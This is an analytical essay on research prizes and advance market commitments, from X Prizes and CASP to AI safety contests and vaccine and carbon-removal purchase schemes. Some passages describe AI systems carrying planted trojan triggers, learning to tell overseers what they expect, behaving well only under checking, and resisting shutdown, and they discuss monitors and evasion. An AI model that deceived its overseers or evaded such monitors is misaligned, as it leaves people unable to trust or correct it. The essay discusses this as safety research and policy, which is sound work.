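The X Prize Foundation set the Ansari purse high enough to attract newcomers but too low to interest the big aerospace companies, according to Kay. Scaled Composites, an aircraft designer, won by twice sending a piloted craft above 100 kilometres within two weeks. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen provided the roughly $30 million it spent, three times the prize. Richard Branson's Virgin Galactic licensed the technology but did not begin commercial passenger flights until 2023. None of the other 25 teams has taken anyone to space.

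Nobody won the Google Lunar X Prize, which required a team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back video. The organisers extended the deadline several times, paid about $5 million for intermediate achievements and let the main prize expire in March 2018. Some teams kept developing landers. SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit, crashed a lander on the Moon in 2019, and the Japanese company ispace crashed two, in 2023 and 2025. Astrobotic, which the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Red Whittaker had founded to enter the contest, launched a lander in 2024 that leaked propellant and never reached the Moon.

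These teams lasted because other people paid for their work. NASA hired Astrobotic to carry instruments, and ispace found investors and customers. SpaceIL depended on donors, some of whom withdrew their support for its second mission in 2023. NASA's contracts also led to landings by two companies that had never entered the contest, Intuitive Machines in 2024 and Firefly Aerospace in 2025. A steady customer may therefore have mattered more than the prize. But SpaceIL's founders started it to compete, and it probably would not have existed otherwise.

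Nesta named its prize on antimicrobial resistance, the spread of bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill, after the 1714 longitude rewards. It wanted a cheap, quick test to help doctors decide whether a patient needed an antibiotic, and which one. The organisers hoped for a winner in about five years, but it took ten. The Swedish company Sysmex Astrego won with a test that identifies a suitable antibiotic for a urinary infection in about 45 minutes, whereas a laboratory usually needs two or three days.

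The winning technology came from research at Uppsala University, and Sysmex, a large Japanese maker of diagnostic equipment, had bought the company in 2022. Neither the research nor the company needed the prize to survive. The losing teams have a harder problem, because health services have little financial reason to buy a rapid test that can cost more than the antibiotic it saves.

Winning was a poor guide to what lasted. The unclaimed lunar prize left more organisations still building spacecraft than the Ansari prize did.

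### How much private money a prize draws in

The usual measure of the money a prize draws in is its leverage:

leverage = competitors' spending ÷ prize money

By this measure, the Ansari prize achieved a ratio of at least 10. Challenge Works cites a similar ratio for the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, in which small teams flew rocket-powered vehicles for $2 million in prizes. Rethink Priorities found estimates between 2 and 50, and guesses that the average large inducement prize achieves between 2 and 10. It had not checked the figures and suspected people had calculated them in different ways. For the Ansari prize alone, it found estimates of 10 and 40, a difference of $300 million.

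The prize is often a small part of what the funder spends. DARPA's second race cost $7.8 million to run, on top of the $2 million prize. If the teams had spent, say, $20 million, the usual formula, which divides their spending by the prize, would give a leverage of 10. Dividing by the full $9.8 million DARPA spent would give about 2.

Competitors' spending is also hard to count. The leading DARPA teams relied heavily on donated equipment, as The Register reported, and somebody has to put a price on it. The $300 million that the X Prize Foundation reported for its lunar teams included government contracts, so it was not all private money. Some sponsors would have spent part of their contribution on similar research anyway. A better measure would be

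extra private spending caused by the prize ÷ everything the funder spent,

but the numerator requires a counterfactual, and Rethink Priorities knew of no systematic study even of the simpler ratio. The published examples probably overstate the usual figure, because people are more likely to study famous prizes than ones that attracted little interest.

I still think large prizes can draw in more than their own value. Scaled Composites alone spent three times the Ansari purse, and Kay reports that Masten spent roughly $2.5 million to win $1.15 million in the lunar lander contest. But this may not hold for other subjects. Thomas Kalil, an American science policy adviser quoted by Rethink Priorities, observed in 2006 that companies sponsor contests for the publicity, and that most areas of science are unlikely to attract such interest. A contest for papers on AI alignment probably wouldn't make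 good television the way a robot car race does. Even when sponsors do pay, their money supports a field only if some of it continues after the contest ends.

### CASP, a contest without a large purse

DARPA stopped after three driverless races, but CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994 without a large cash prize. It tests how well researchers can predict the shape a protein folds into from the sequence of amino acids in its chain.

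The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures other scientists have solved, or will soon solve, but have not yet published. Research groups submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental structures. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures roughly how much of the protein chain is close to its correct position. The groups then meet to discuss which methods worked and publish the results.

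About 35 groups took part in CASP in 1994 and about 100 in 2020. Groups kept entering through long periods when predictions for the hardest proteins barely improved. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, achieved a median score of 92, which the organisers considered comparable to experimental accuracy. A prize for the first team to reach that standard would have ended then, but CASP continued with harder problems, such as groups of proteins that bind together.

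CASP is good evidence that a contest can last without a large purse, but weaker evidence that repetition matters more than money, because it differs from the DARPA races in other ways. Entrants need computers and a few researchers, while a leading DARPA vehicle cost well over $1 million. A high ranking helps a scientist publish papers and win grants, so entering can be worthwhile even without a prize. Structural biology also had university posts and public funding before CASP began, so CASP did not have to create jobs for its researchers. It did give them a shared standard of judgement, the fourth criterion of durability.

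The lunar lander contest ran every year from 2006 to 2009 and paid out its whole purse, but it left much less behind. It attracted four teams in the first year, then eight, nine and three. Its two winners have since closed. Armadillo Aerospace stopped work in 2013, and Masten Space Systems went bankrupt in 2022. They probably had too few customers.

How a repeated contest distributes its rewards may also matter. Hofstetter and colleagues, whose work Rethink Priorities summarises, ran an online experiment and analysed 260 innovation contests. They found that when contests followed one another, giving the whole reward to the winner reduced the later effort of people who had received nothing the first time. CASP gives every group a score and explains where its predictions went wrong, which may be worth more to a losing team than a small cash prize.

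An organiser of the Indy Autonomous Challenge, in which nine teams from 21 universities raced driverless cars, told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022) that it began partly in the hope of bringing back the excitement of the DARPA contests. This suggests that university driverless racing had faded after 2007.

CASP is vulnerable because it has long relied on NIH grants for much of its organisation. In 2025 the magazine Science reported that the contest was close to ending because this money was running out. Protein prediction would continue without CASP, since biologists and drug companies need the results, but the groups would lose the test they use to compare their methods.

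## Prize contests in AI safety

Prize contests in AI safety have been much smaller than those for driverless cars and Moon landers. Five of them, held between 2017 and 2023, offered sums from $5,000 to $250,000, and most entrants needed only a computer and some spare time. The organisers usually hoped to find new researchers as well as new results.

### The AI Alignment Prize

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano paid for the AI Alignment Prize, which opened in November 2017 and rewarded new work on alignment. The first round drew over 40 entries, and the organisers awarded $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano declared the prize a success in *From Announcement*.

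The next three rounds attracted 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a page on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers. The payments the page lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000, although it gives the total as $50,000.

The organisers then closed the prize. Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote in *Announcement* that it had stimulated a lot of good work but that participation kept falling. Slepnev added in the comments that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He also thought that a contest with fewer entries would lose prestige and attract even fewer. A reader replied that fewer rivals give each entrant a better chance, so the number of entries should settle above zero. Both effects are plausible. In the entrant's formula, fewer rivals raise the chance of winning, while lost prestige reduces the side benefits.

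One winner suggested that about 30 newcomers had tried early on and given up because the winning entries looked too polished to beat. Another reader complained that the money went to people who would have done the work anyway. At least two entrants were exceptions. One winner had developed an idea in five to ten hours a week while researching molecule design, and another entrant probably would not have written up a research agenda as soon, or at all, without the prize.

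Slepnev concluded that beginners need gradual rewards, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring, which would be closer to a fellowship, might work better than a competition. A defender of the prize thought a year was too short a trial, because able people need time to learn the subject and confidence that the money will still be there when they finish.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, ran a contest in January and February 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The problem is how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains it with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A robber might tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still seems to be there after it is gone. If people reward answers that look right to them, the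 system may learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. It would then give the same answers as an honest system in every case that people could check.

The Alignment Research Center had a list of counterexamples, which are imagined situations in which a training method would fail. Under its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample on the list, and an especially promising new idea could earn $50,000.

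The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000, but nobody won a $50,000 prize. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, some of which contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen, but most entries explored approaches its researchers had already considered.

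The contest may have worked better as training. ARC had said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and it was willing to pay for ideas it already had. One entrant reported pursuing several approaches that led nowhere but learning some basics of machine learning in the process. ARC did not continue the contest. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it said it had no plans to judge proposals sent after the February deadline, though it might consider a promising one.

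### Two contests with measurable results

Language models usually improve as their developers make them larger and train them on more text. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, a model had to finish the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", because they had learned the usual version more thoroughly.

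The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000: ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000 (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, or $55,000 at the advertised rate. They awarded no second or grand prizes, mainly because the winning tasks did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world. In the results announcement, they still judged the tasks useful for understanding language models.

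The organisers tried to prevent entrants from exploiting the rules. A list of true-or-false questions with the answers swapped would appear to show inverse scaling, because better models would get more of them "wrong", so they paid people to check the answers. They also tested entries on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind so that nobody could win with a quirk of one company's models.

Some of the winning results did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) describes tests on a Google model trained with about five times more computing power than those in the contest. Performance began to improve again on 7 of the 11 tasks, although McKenzie and colleagues note that on 3 of those the largest version still did worse than the smallest. The contest ended after its two planned rounds, but it left a public set of tasks that outside researchers were already using.

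The Trojan Detection Challenge took place in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A trojan is behaviour that someone plants in an AI system and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Entrants had to tell trojaned image-recognition systems from clean ones, work out what the trojans did, or build trojans that were harder to detect. The contest's *Prizes* page lists a $50,000 prize pool. The largest track had 175 participants, according to *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), a page on CodaLab, which hosted the contest.

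The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen trojaned system as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 50%. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best existing detector scored 74% and the winner 99.98%. In the final round, entrants faced trojans built with one of the best methods from the evasion track. The best existing detector scored 60% on these, and two entrants' detectors scored 100%.

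The organisers were pleased with these gains and ran the contest again in 2023, with large language models added and a smaller prize pool of $30,000. The largest track that year had 188 participants. No other contest with a measurable goal ran for a second year.

### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards organisers mainly wanted to attract people who had never worked on alignment. They set one problem on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, and another on how to design a system that lets people shut it down. They asked for summaries of about 500 words and offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry.

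The contest closed in May 2023 with 118 submissions. Seven won final prizes totalling $61,000, and the results summary also reports five honourable mentions of $1,000. The largest award, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley for two theorems about the shutdown problem and a proposed solution.

The judges were interested but cautious. Nate Soares, who had helped define the shutdown problem, thought that an impossibility proof by another winner, Maximilian Snyder, would be a useful tool for analysing proposals. John Wentworth praised a different winner's understanding but did not find the proposal particularly promising. The organisers had said beforehand that they were unsure how useful the contest would be, and they held it only once.

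Open Philanthropy helped fund both contests, recommending a $75,000 grant for the Awards after giving $49,500 towards the Inverse Scaling Prize.

### Who entered, and who stayed

The average payment per entry shows how weak the financial incentive was. The table leaves out the Trojan Detection Challenge, which counted participants in each track instead of entries.

| Contest | Entries | Paid | Average per entry |
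|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 99 | $60,000 | $610 |
| ELK | 197 | $274,000 | $1,390 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | $55,000 | $560 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | $66,000 | $560 |

A serious entry could easily take a week, so most people must have entered for some reason other than the prize money, such as interest in the problem, reputation or the hope of a job. In *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, Wildeford (2022) adds that people often have no savings to live on while they compete. He recommends paying some entrants in advance and offering many smaller prizes.

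In their announcements, the organisers named most of the winners but did not say how many were newcomers, and no one has published a count of how many still work on AI safety in 2026. The names suggest some overlap between contests. Abram Demski won in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize and again in the ELK contest. Thane Ruthenis won prizes from ARC and from the AI Alignment Awards. Ethan Perez, who helped to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, co-wrote a winning entry to the AI Alignment Awards but took no money because he had advised the Awards' organisers.

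Tracing the winners would take fairly little work. Comparing them with people who narrowly missed a prize would be more informative, since the two groups were probably similar before the judging.

### The Center for AI Safety's estimates

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has tried to estimate how much future research a contest produces. Its *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares the Trojan Detection Challenge with a workshop and a social event at the same conference.

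Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year. This is a year of work, done now, by an average research scientist at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model estimates

research years = role × ability × ∫ (time worked × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying in AI) dt,

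with the integral running over 60 years. It makes this calculation with and without the event, and the difference is the benefit.

The estimate for the trojan contest, which cost $65,000, has four steps.

1. Suppose each participant moves 1% of a 60-year career from irrelevant work to work as useful as adversarial robustness. That is 0.6 research years each. The model's total of 120 implies about 200 participants.
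2. The model then weights people by role. A professor counts as ten scientists, while an engineer or a doctoral student counts as a tenth of one. Because the contest attracted many engineers, the total falls to 45.
3. Trojan research counts as ten times more relevant than adversarial robustness. The model assumes that the scientists, professors and students already spent half their time on it, and half on work with a relevance of 0.1. Their average relevance is therefore 5.05, and the contest raises it to 5.15. Together with the work done during the contest, this brings the total to 360.
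4. Some participants will leave AI research or become less productive, and the model values research 20% less for each year of delay. Work done ten years from now therefore counts for only about 11% of its present value (0.8¹⁰). The final estimate is 26 research years.

| Programme | Cost | Research years | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
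| Social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Funding a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social event appears to be about 75 times as cost-effective as the contest, largely because it cost only about $15 per person and attracted more professors, but it would be much harder to expand. The Center for AI Safety doesn't treat the ranking as a reason to stop running contests, and it says most of its inputs are guesses made after "a short moment of thought".

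The estimate depends most on a guess about the topic's relevance. It rises from 26 research years to 490 for a hypothetical contest on a topic ten times as relevant as trojans, with $15,000 less in prizes. Reasonable people could disagree about relevance enough to change the results more than a thousandfold.

The model also assumes that a contest shifts people's research slightly for the rest of their careers, while a funded scientist stops doing relevant work on the day the grant ends. These assumptions favour the contest and the social event, and nobody measured either effect. The Center recommends studying participants' research records with a control group, much as Sigurdson did for the 2005 robot race. The Center was assessing its own programmes, and Dan Hendrycks, who helped to organise the trojan contest, gave guidance on the model.

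### Delaney's case for and against prizes

In the July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes*, Oscar Delaney argues that a prize suits a problem when nobody can predict who will solve it and anyone can check the solution. Publicity also helps.

His example of an easily checked problem comes from a recent contest by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They planted a hidden trigger in a language model that anyone could download, and offered $50,000 for identifying it. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a smaller contest with four hidden triggers and $1,000 for each. Five entries succeeded at least in part, and two found all four triggers.

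Contests to find triggers planted in AI systems are easy to judge because the organisers know the answer. Someone inspecting a new system for dangerous behaviour doesn't know whether there is anything to find. A method that finds planted triggers may miss behaviour that arose by accident during training, so winning such a contest is only partial evidence that the method would work on a new system.

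Delaney also sees good opportunities in hardware that verifies how people use AI chips, for which a funder could offer an advance market commitment. He suggests prizes for AI control, which means keeping a system safe even if it is trying to cause harm. Contestants could try to build a weak model that catches a stronger one's malicious actions with a given reliability and limited computing power. He thinks policy research is a poor fit because there is no objective way to recognise a good project.

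He worries that a large prize could draw researchers away from more important work, even if the organisers wrote its rules well. He also shares the economist Brian Wright's concern about secrecy and duplicated work. He suggests paying for partial results on condition that the winners publish them.

Some safety contests have already reduced secrecy. The trojan contest required prizewinners to give the organisers their code, and invited the first-placed teams to help write the paper on the results. ARC's rules let it publish an idea during the contest, with credit, if several people had submitted something similar. One ARC prizewinner, David Dalrymple, suggested giving a quarter of his prize to Scott Viteri, whose earlier comment had made Dalrymple about twice as likely to think of the idea. But these were small contests among people who largely shared a cause, and teams competing for $100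 million might behave differently.

Delaney's most distinctive argument is that prizes let donors pay later. Some new donors who made their money from AI would prefer this because they expect their investments to keep growing quickly. If a donor's money grows by 40% a year, a $1 million grant today costs as much as a $1.96 million prize paid in two years. Donors who wait might also be able to use better AI systems to help judge the entries.

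A reader objected that delaying the prize gains nothing if researchers could earn the same return themselves. The later prize would be worth exactly $1 million today to researchers who could earn 40% a year, and about $1.62 million to those who could earn only 10%. Even they would need something to live on for two years, and they might not win. Delaying payment therefore suits companies and people with savings much better than students, whom a field often most needs to recruit. Delaney himself suggests combining prizes with grants.

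### Why "solve alignment" is a poor winning condition

A prize for solving alignment would need a test that a dangerous system could not pass. Good behaviour during testing is not enough, since a system might behave well only while people can check its answers. ARC's rules avoided this problem by asking for a proposal that survived every known counterexample. This is a weaker standard, because such a proposal could still fail against a counterexample that nobody had thought of.

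Researchers also disagree about what needs solving. The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards chose the shutdown problem for their contest because they thought it was one of the most important open problems. After the announcement, a researcher who had worked on the problem commented that its technical side was mostly solved and that the remaining difficulty was getting companies to use the solutions. If specialists cannot agree whether someone has already met a goal, a large prize for meeting it would probably end in a dispute.

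A precise condition can also become outdated. Delaney points to declining interest in sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. A prize for improving them could have kept people working on the method after interest in it had declined elsewhere in the field.

One response is to let experts decide who has won. Delaney imagines a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with great confidence that someone had solved alignment. This avoids a faulty written test, but entrants may try to please the panel. When the AI Alignment Awards named their judges, the machine-learning researcher Sam Bowman warned that a large prize, subjective criteria and a small circle of judges would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. The organisers replied that nobody had yet defined the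 core problems well enough for precise scoring.

Rethink Priorities reached a similar view in a brief 2022 study of very large alignment prizes. It thought outsiders would be reluctant to compete if winning meant only that five alignment researchers liked their idea. Starting from the Millennium Prizes, which offered $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems, it guessed that a reasonably successful alignment prize would attract 175,000 hours of research, so a $100 million prize would cost about $570 an hour. By comparison, hiring a scientist would cost $250 an hour, based on the Center for AI Safety's figure of $500,000 for a 2,000-hour year. The prize would cost far less if nobody won, but Rethink Priorities feared that an unclaimed prize could damage the field's reputation.

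Another reply is to divide the problem and pay for partial results. Rethink Priorities leaned towards this, preferably with engineering tasks that clearly either work or don't. Smaller prizes also reduce entrants' risk and let them find out early whether they have understood what the judges want. But somebody still has to decide which parts matter. The Inverse Scaling Prize's organisers measured results carefully, but they still had to judge real-world importance before awarding the larger prizes.

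A reader of Delaney's essay proposed a prize with no winning condition. For each of ten years, ten successive annual juries would each give $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in that year, at a total cost of $1 billion. Later juries could correct earlier juries' mistakes. But researchers would have to guess what people will value up to ten years later, so the scheme would work more like a recognition prize than a contest with a target.

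## Advance market commitments

In an advance market commitment (AMC), a buyer promises to purchase a product before companies invest in it, so they can work out beforehand what they will earn. The winners of most contests still have to find customers. The first large AMC, launched in 2009, paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis.

### How the vaccine commitment paid

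The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries. A vaccine existed for the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines for the other strains were in late clinical trials, but poor countries lacked a supply.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains the shortage as a "hold-up" problem. Once a company has built an expensive vaccine factory, it cannot get the money back, so buyers can push the price down to little more than the cost of running the factory. A company that expects this will build a small factory or none.

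Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the scheme, which was run by GAVI, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. A manufacturer that joined had to supply an agreed number of doses each year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it received a top-up of $3.50 on each early dose, so it earned $7 on an early dose and at most $3.50 on a later one. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) describes this as a premium at the start in exchange for long-term supply at a lower price.

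The total top-up depended on how much the manufacturer promised to supply:

share of the fund = (doses promised per year ÷ 200 million) × $1.5 billion

The 200 million was the number of doses poor countries were expected to need each year. In the first round, in 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to $225 million. At a subsidy of $3.50 a dose, that money would last for about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply. If GAVI bought all 300 million doses over ten years at the full basic price of $3.50, each company would receive $1.05 billion from the basic price and $225 million from the fund, an average of $4.25 a dose.

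A plain subsidy of $3.50 a dose would have worked less well, because a larger factory would only have brought the money in sooner. A single manufacturer making 30 million doses a year would have collected the whole $1.5 billion in about 14 years, and one making 60 million would have collected it in about seven. Under the share rule, promising 60 million doses instead of 30 million doubled the top-up from $225 million to $450 million.

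### What the vaccine commitment achieved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and manufacturers were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, nearly half of the children in those countries were vaccinated, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that, in total, more than 150 million children were immunised and 700,000 lives were saved.

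Those figures describe the vaccine, and some children would have received it without the AMC. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual. Their best substitute is a comparison with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which GAVI bought over a similar period without an AMC. The pneumococcal vaccine's coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster, and its shortages were less severe. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer babies would have been immunised.

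The comparison uses only one other vaccine, rotavirus, and all three economists had helped to design the AMC. They give reasons for rejecting the other candidates. Yellow fever vaccine, for example, was little used in rich countries, so it offered no global rate to catch up with. Still, anything else that slowed the uptake of rotavirus vaccine would make the AMC look more effective than it was.

Critics have focused on the cost. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, the Rethink Priorities review (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), quotes an estimate of $4,722 per child saved, which is expensive compared with other vaccine programmes. Kremer and colleagues cite $83 per year of healthy life saved. The two estimates are closer than they look, because Kremer and colleagues' totals imply roughly 38 healthy years per life saved, which puts the critics' estimate at about $120 per healthy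 year.

The disagreement is mostly about what to compare these figures with. The World Health Organization calls a programme highly cost-effective if a healthy year costs less than a country's average annual income, and both figures are well below that threshold. A donor with a fixed budget would want to know whether other vaccines could save more children for the same money, and the critics think they could.

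The price was probably higher than it needed to be. Both companies stayed when it fell to $2.90, and a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, was reportedly ready to sell at $2. Kremer and colleagues reply that the designers couldn't have known this, and that offering too little was more dangerous than offering too much. On one set of assumptions, $3.50 was the better choice if there was even a 4% chance that the companies would refuse $2.

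The AMC is much weaker evidence about research. GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished their vaccines before it began, so it mainly tested whether a promise to buy could get factories built. If the AMC encouraged any research, it was most likely on the Serum Institute's cheaper vaccine, which qualified in 2019, because GAVI had held back part of the fund for later entrants. But that vaccine had also received substantial grants. Kudymowa and colleagues concluded in 2022 that nobody had yet tested an AMC as a way to encourage research.

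### Buying carbon removal before the technology was ready

Frontier, which Stripe, Google, Shopify and other companies set up in 2022, is a harder test. It promised to spend $1 billion by 2030 on carbon dioxide taken out of the air and stored permanently. Some suppliers bury plant waste, some spread crushed rock that reacts with carbon dioxide, and some filter the air with machines. By Frontier's count, only about a dozen companies were attempting any of this in 2022.

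Most of the money goes into "offtakes", which Frontier defines as binding contracts to buy future tonnes at an agreed price if the supplier delivers them. Younger companies can get "prepurchases", which Frontier pays in advance and which are closer to grants. Offtakes are pull funding, and in 2025 they made up $254 million of the $264 million Frontier contracted, according to its *Annual update 2025* (2026).

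| Frontier's purchases by October 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Value of contracts | $679 million |
| Carbon removal contracted | 1,835,427 tonnes |
| Carbon removal delivered | 91,837 tonnes |

These totals, from Frontier's *Progress* page, give an average price of about $370 a tonne. Suppliers have delivered only 5% of the tonnes they promised, more than two-thirds of them in the past year. Many suppliers delivered late or fell short in 2025 because equipment failed, storage sites opened late or certification took longer than planned. Frontier warns that some tonnes may never arrive, but it will not have to pay for undelivered tonnes under offtake contracts.

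The number of suppliers has grown quickly. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) counts hundreds of companies using more than 20 methods. By the end of 2025, Frontier had made about 40 prepurchases and 18 offtakes, and some companies received both. By the end of 2024, it had been the first customer of 26 of the 33 companies it had prepurchased from, according to its *Annual update 2024* (2025).

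Frontier can't take credit for the whole increase. Several governments passed laws to support carbon removal over the same period, and Microsoft bought far more of it. *Reflecting on Progress*, a review of the market in 2025, attributes roughly 90% of that year's purchases to Microsoft. Frontier points to more than 350 new corporate buyers since 2022, but with purchases this concentrated, the market effectively lacks several independent sources of money.

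The evidence on research is thinner, because Frontier counts companies, contracts and tonnes in its updates, not researchers or papers. The best sign of a research community is the work on measuring carbon removal. A company that spreads rock on farmland has to show how much carbon the rock absorbed, which takes soil samples and, increasingly, models. In 2022 no independent registry had rules for certifying permanent carbon removal, but registries have now certified deliveries by all the main methods, so suppliers have something like a shared standard for judging their work.

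The commitment to buy did not bring people to every promising method, however. Frontier thinks that grinding up alkaline rock and leaving it in piles to absorb carbon dioxide could eventually remove more than 10 billion tonnes a year, but only a handful of the 500 or more companies it had assessed were working on this. Frontier itself spent much of 2025 studying the method and made a prepurchase from one company. Frontier's *Purchasing perspectives* reports that more than half of its contracted money has gone to methods based on plants and organic waste. These are among the better understood methods, and companies paid only on delivery have good reason to choose ones that already work.

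### Suppliers who need a buyer

An AMC creates suppliers that depend on continued purchases. The vaccine manufacturers had fairly secure demand because GAVI still wanted doses after the top-ups ran out, and the manufacturers could also sell to rich countries. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was paying $137 a dose in 2019.

Hardly anyone gains personally from storing a tonne of carbon dioxide underground, so once voluntary buyers leave, governments have to pay for carbon removal or require polluters to pay. Frontier says future demand is its main worry. In June 2026 its members committed another $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion, and it plans to concentrate on 10 to 15 large contracts lasting eight to ten years. It will favour places where public policy is likely to cover the cost by the time a contract ends. Few funders who start a field plan so explicitly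 for their own departure, but this plan depends on laws that mostly don't exist yet.

A buyer can help create a research community only if making the product requires continuing research. Once regulators had approved the pneumococcal vaccine, a manufacturer could keep earning payments by making identical doses. A carbon removal company, however, has to keep cutting its costs and improving its measurements, so it has a reason to employ scientists for years.

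Even then, the company may keep its results secret, and it has little reason to train people for its competitors. Frontier partly addresses this problem with push funding, in the form of separate research grants whose recipients must share their findings.

### Devices to keep data centres from training models

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Each country would need to know that the other was not secretly training more powerful systems. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, called on engineers to build kits that make an existing data centre "inference-only", meaning that it could run finished models for customers but not train new ones. Delaney suggests an AMC for a set number of these kits.

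One way to build them relies on a difference in network traffic. Machines training a model together must keep exchanging corrections to it, while machines answering customers' questions can work almost independently. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for a model with 671 billion adjustable numbers. At two bytes per number, one set of corrections is about 1.3 terabytes. If a group of machines sends and receives a set every ten seconds, the traffic is about 270 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering questions needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

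They then tried a limit of one megabyte a second on four chips in two machines. Training produced two to three gigabytes of traffic a second and was easy to detect. Generating text, images and video stayed under the limit, apart from a short burst when the model loaded. A training method designed to use less traffic still exceeded it. But the monitor was software controlled by the data centre's owner, who could easily have falsified its reports. A product that rival governments would trust needs secure hardware, and nobody has shown that the method works on a full-sized cluster.

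The technology is nevertheless fairly close to ready. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the plan's monitoring equipment would be ready in one to two years, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* judges that secure traffic limiters could be in place within a year. Kokotajlo's group expects the monitoring equipment to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that participants at a Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a basic version of a related device, which would help inspectors check an owner's claims about what a data centre is running.

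*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best terms for an AMC depend heavily on how far the product has developed. When it is nearly ready, the main task is to get enough production capacity built, as it was for the vaccine. A device fund could therefore copy the share rule and pay manufacturers according to how many devices they could make each year.

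The largest difference from the vaccine is that few customers want the product. Poor countries asked for vaccines and usually paid part of the price. A data centre's owner has no commercial reason to install a device that restricts what the data centre can do, and would probably do so only under a law or treaty. Kokotajlo's group gives its plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. If the AMC paid when devices were made, the funder might end up with devices that nobody uses. If it paid only when they were installed, the manufacturer would bear the political risk and might not invest at all. Paying on manufacture seems better if the purpose is to have devices ready when governments want them, but the funder should then regard the money as insurance.

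The devices would need continuing research, because people would keep looking for ways round them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not know whether newer training methods could stay under a traffic limit, or whether the largest AI companies' ordinary work would exceed it. A payment per device would not cover that research once the funder had approved a design. The contract could require manufacturers to pass new tests every year, with independent researchers paid to try to defeat the devices. Those researchers would be the start of a field, and grants would suit them better than a purchase contract. Push funding already pays for some of this work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did their project in a mentoring programme, and Astral Codex Ten's author recommended grants to groups developing the equipment.

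### Which safety products a funder can specify

A purchase contract needs a countable unit and a test that an outsider can run without trusting the manufacturer. Any product that passes the test must be useful, and the definition must stay valid long enough to build a factory and fill the orders.

| Product | Unit | Test | What could make the test outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal vaccine | A dose | Clinical trials against the relevant strains | A shift in the common strains |
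| Carbon removal | A tonne stored | Direct measurement, or a model checked against it | Better evidence on how much carbon stays stored |
| Inference-only device | A working device | Blocks training, allows ordinary use and resists tampering | Training methods that need less traffic |

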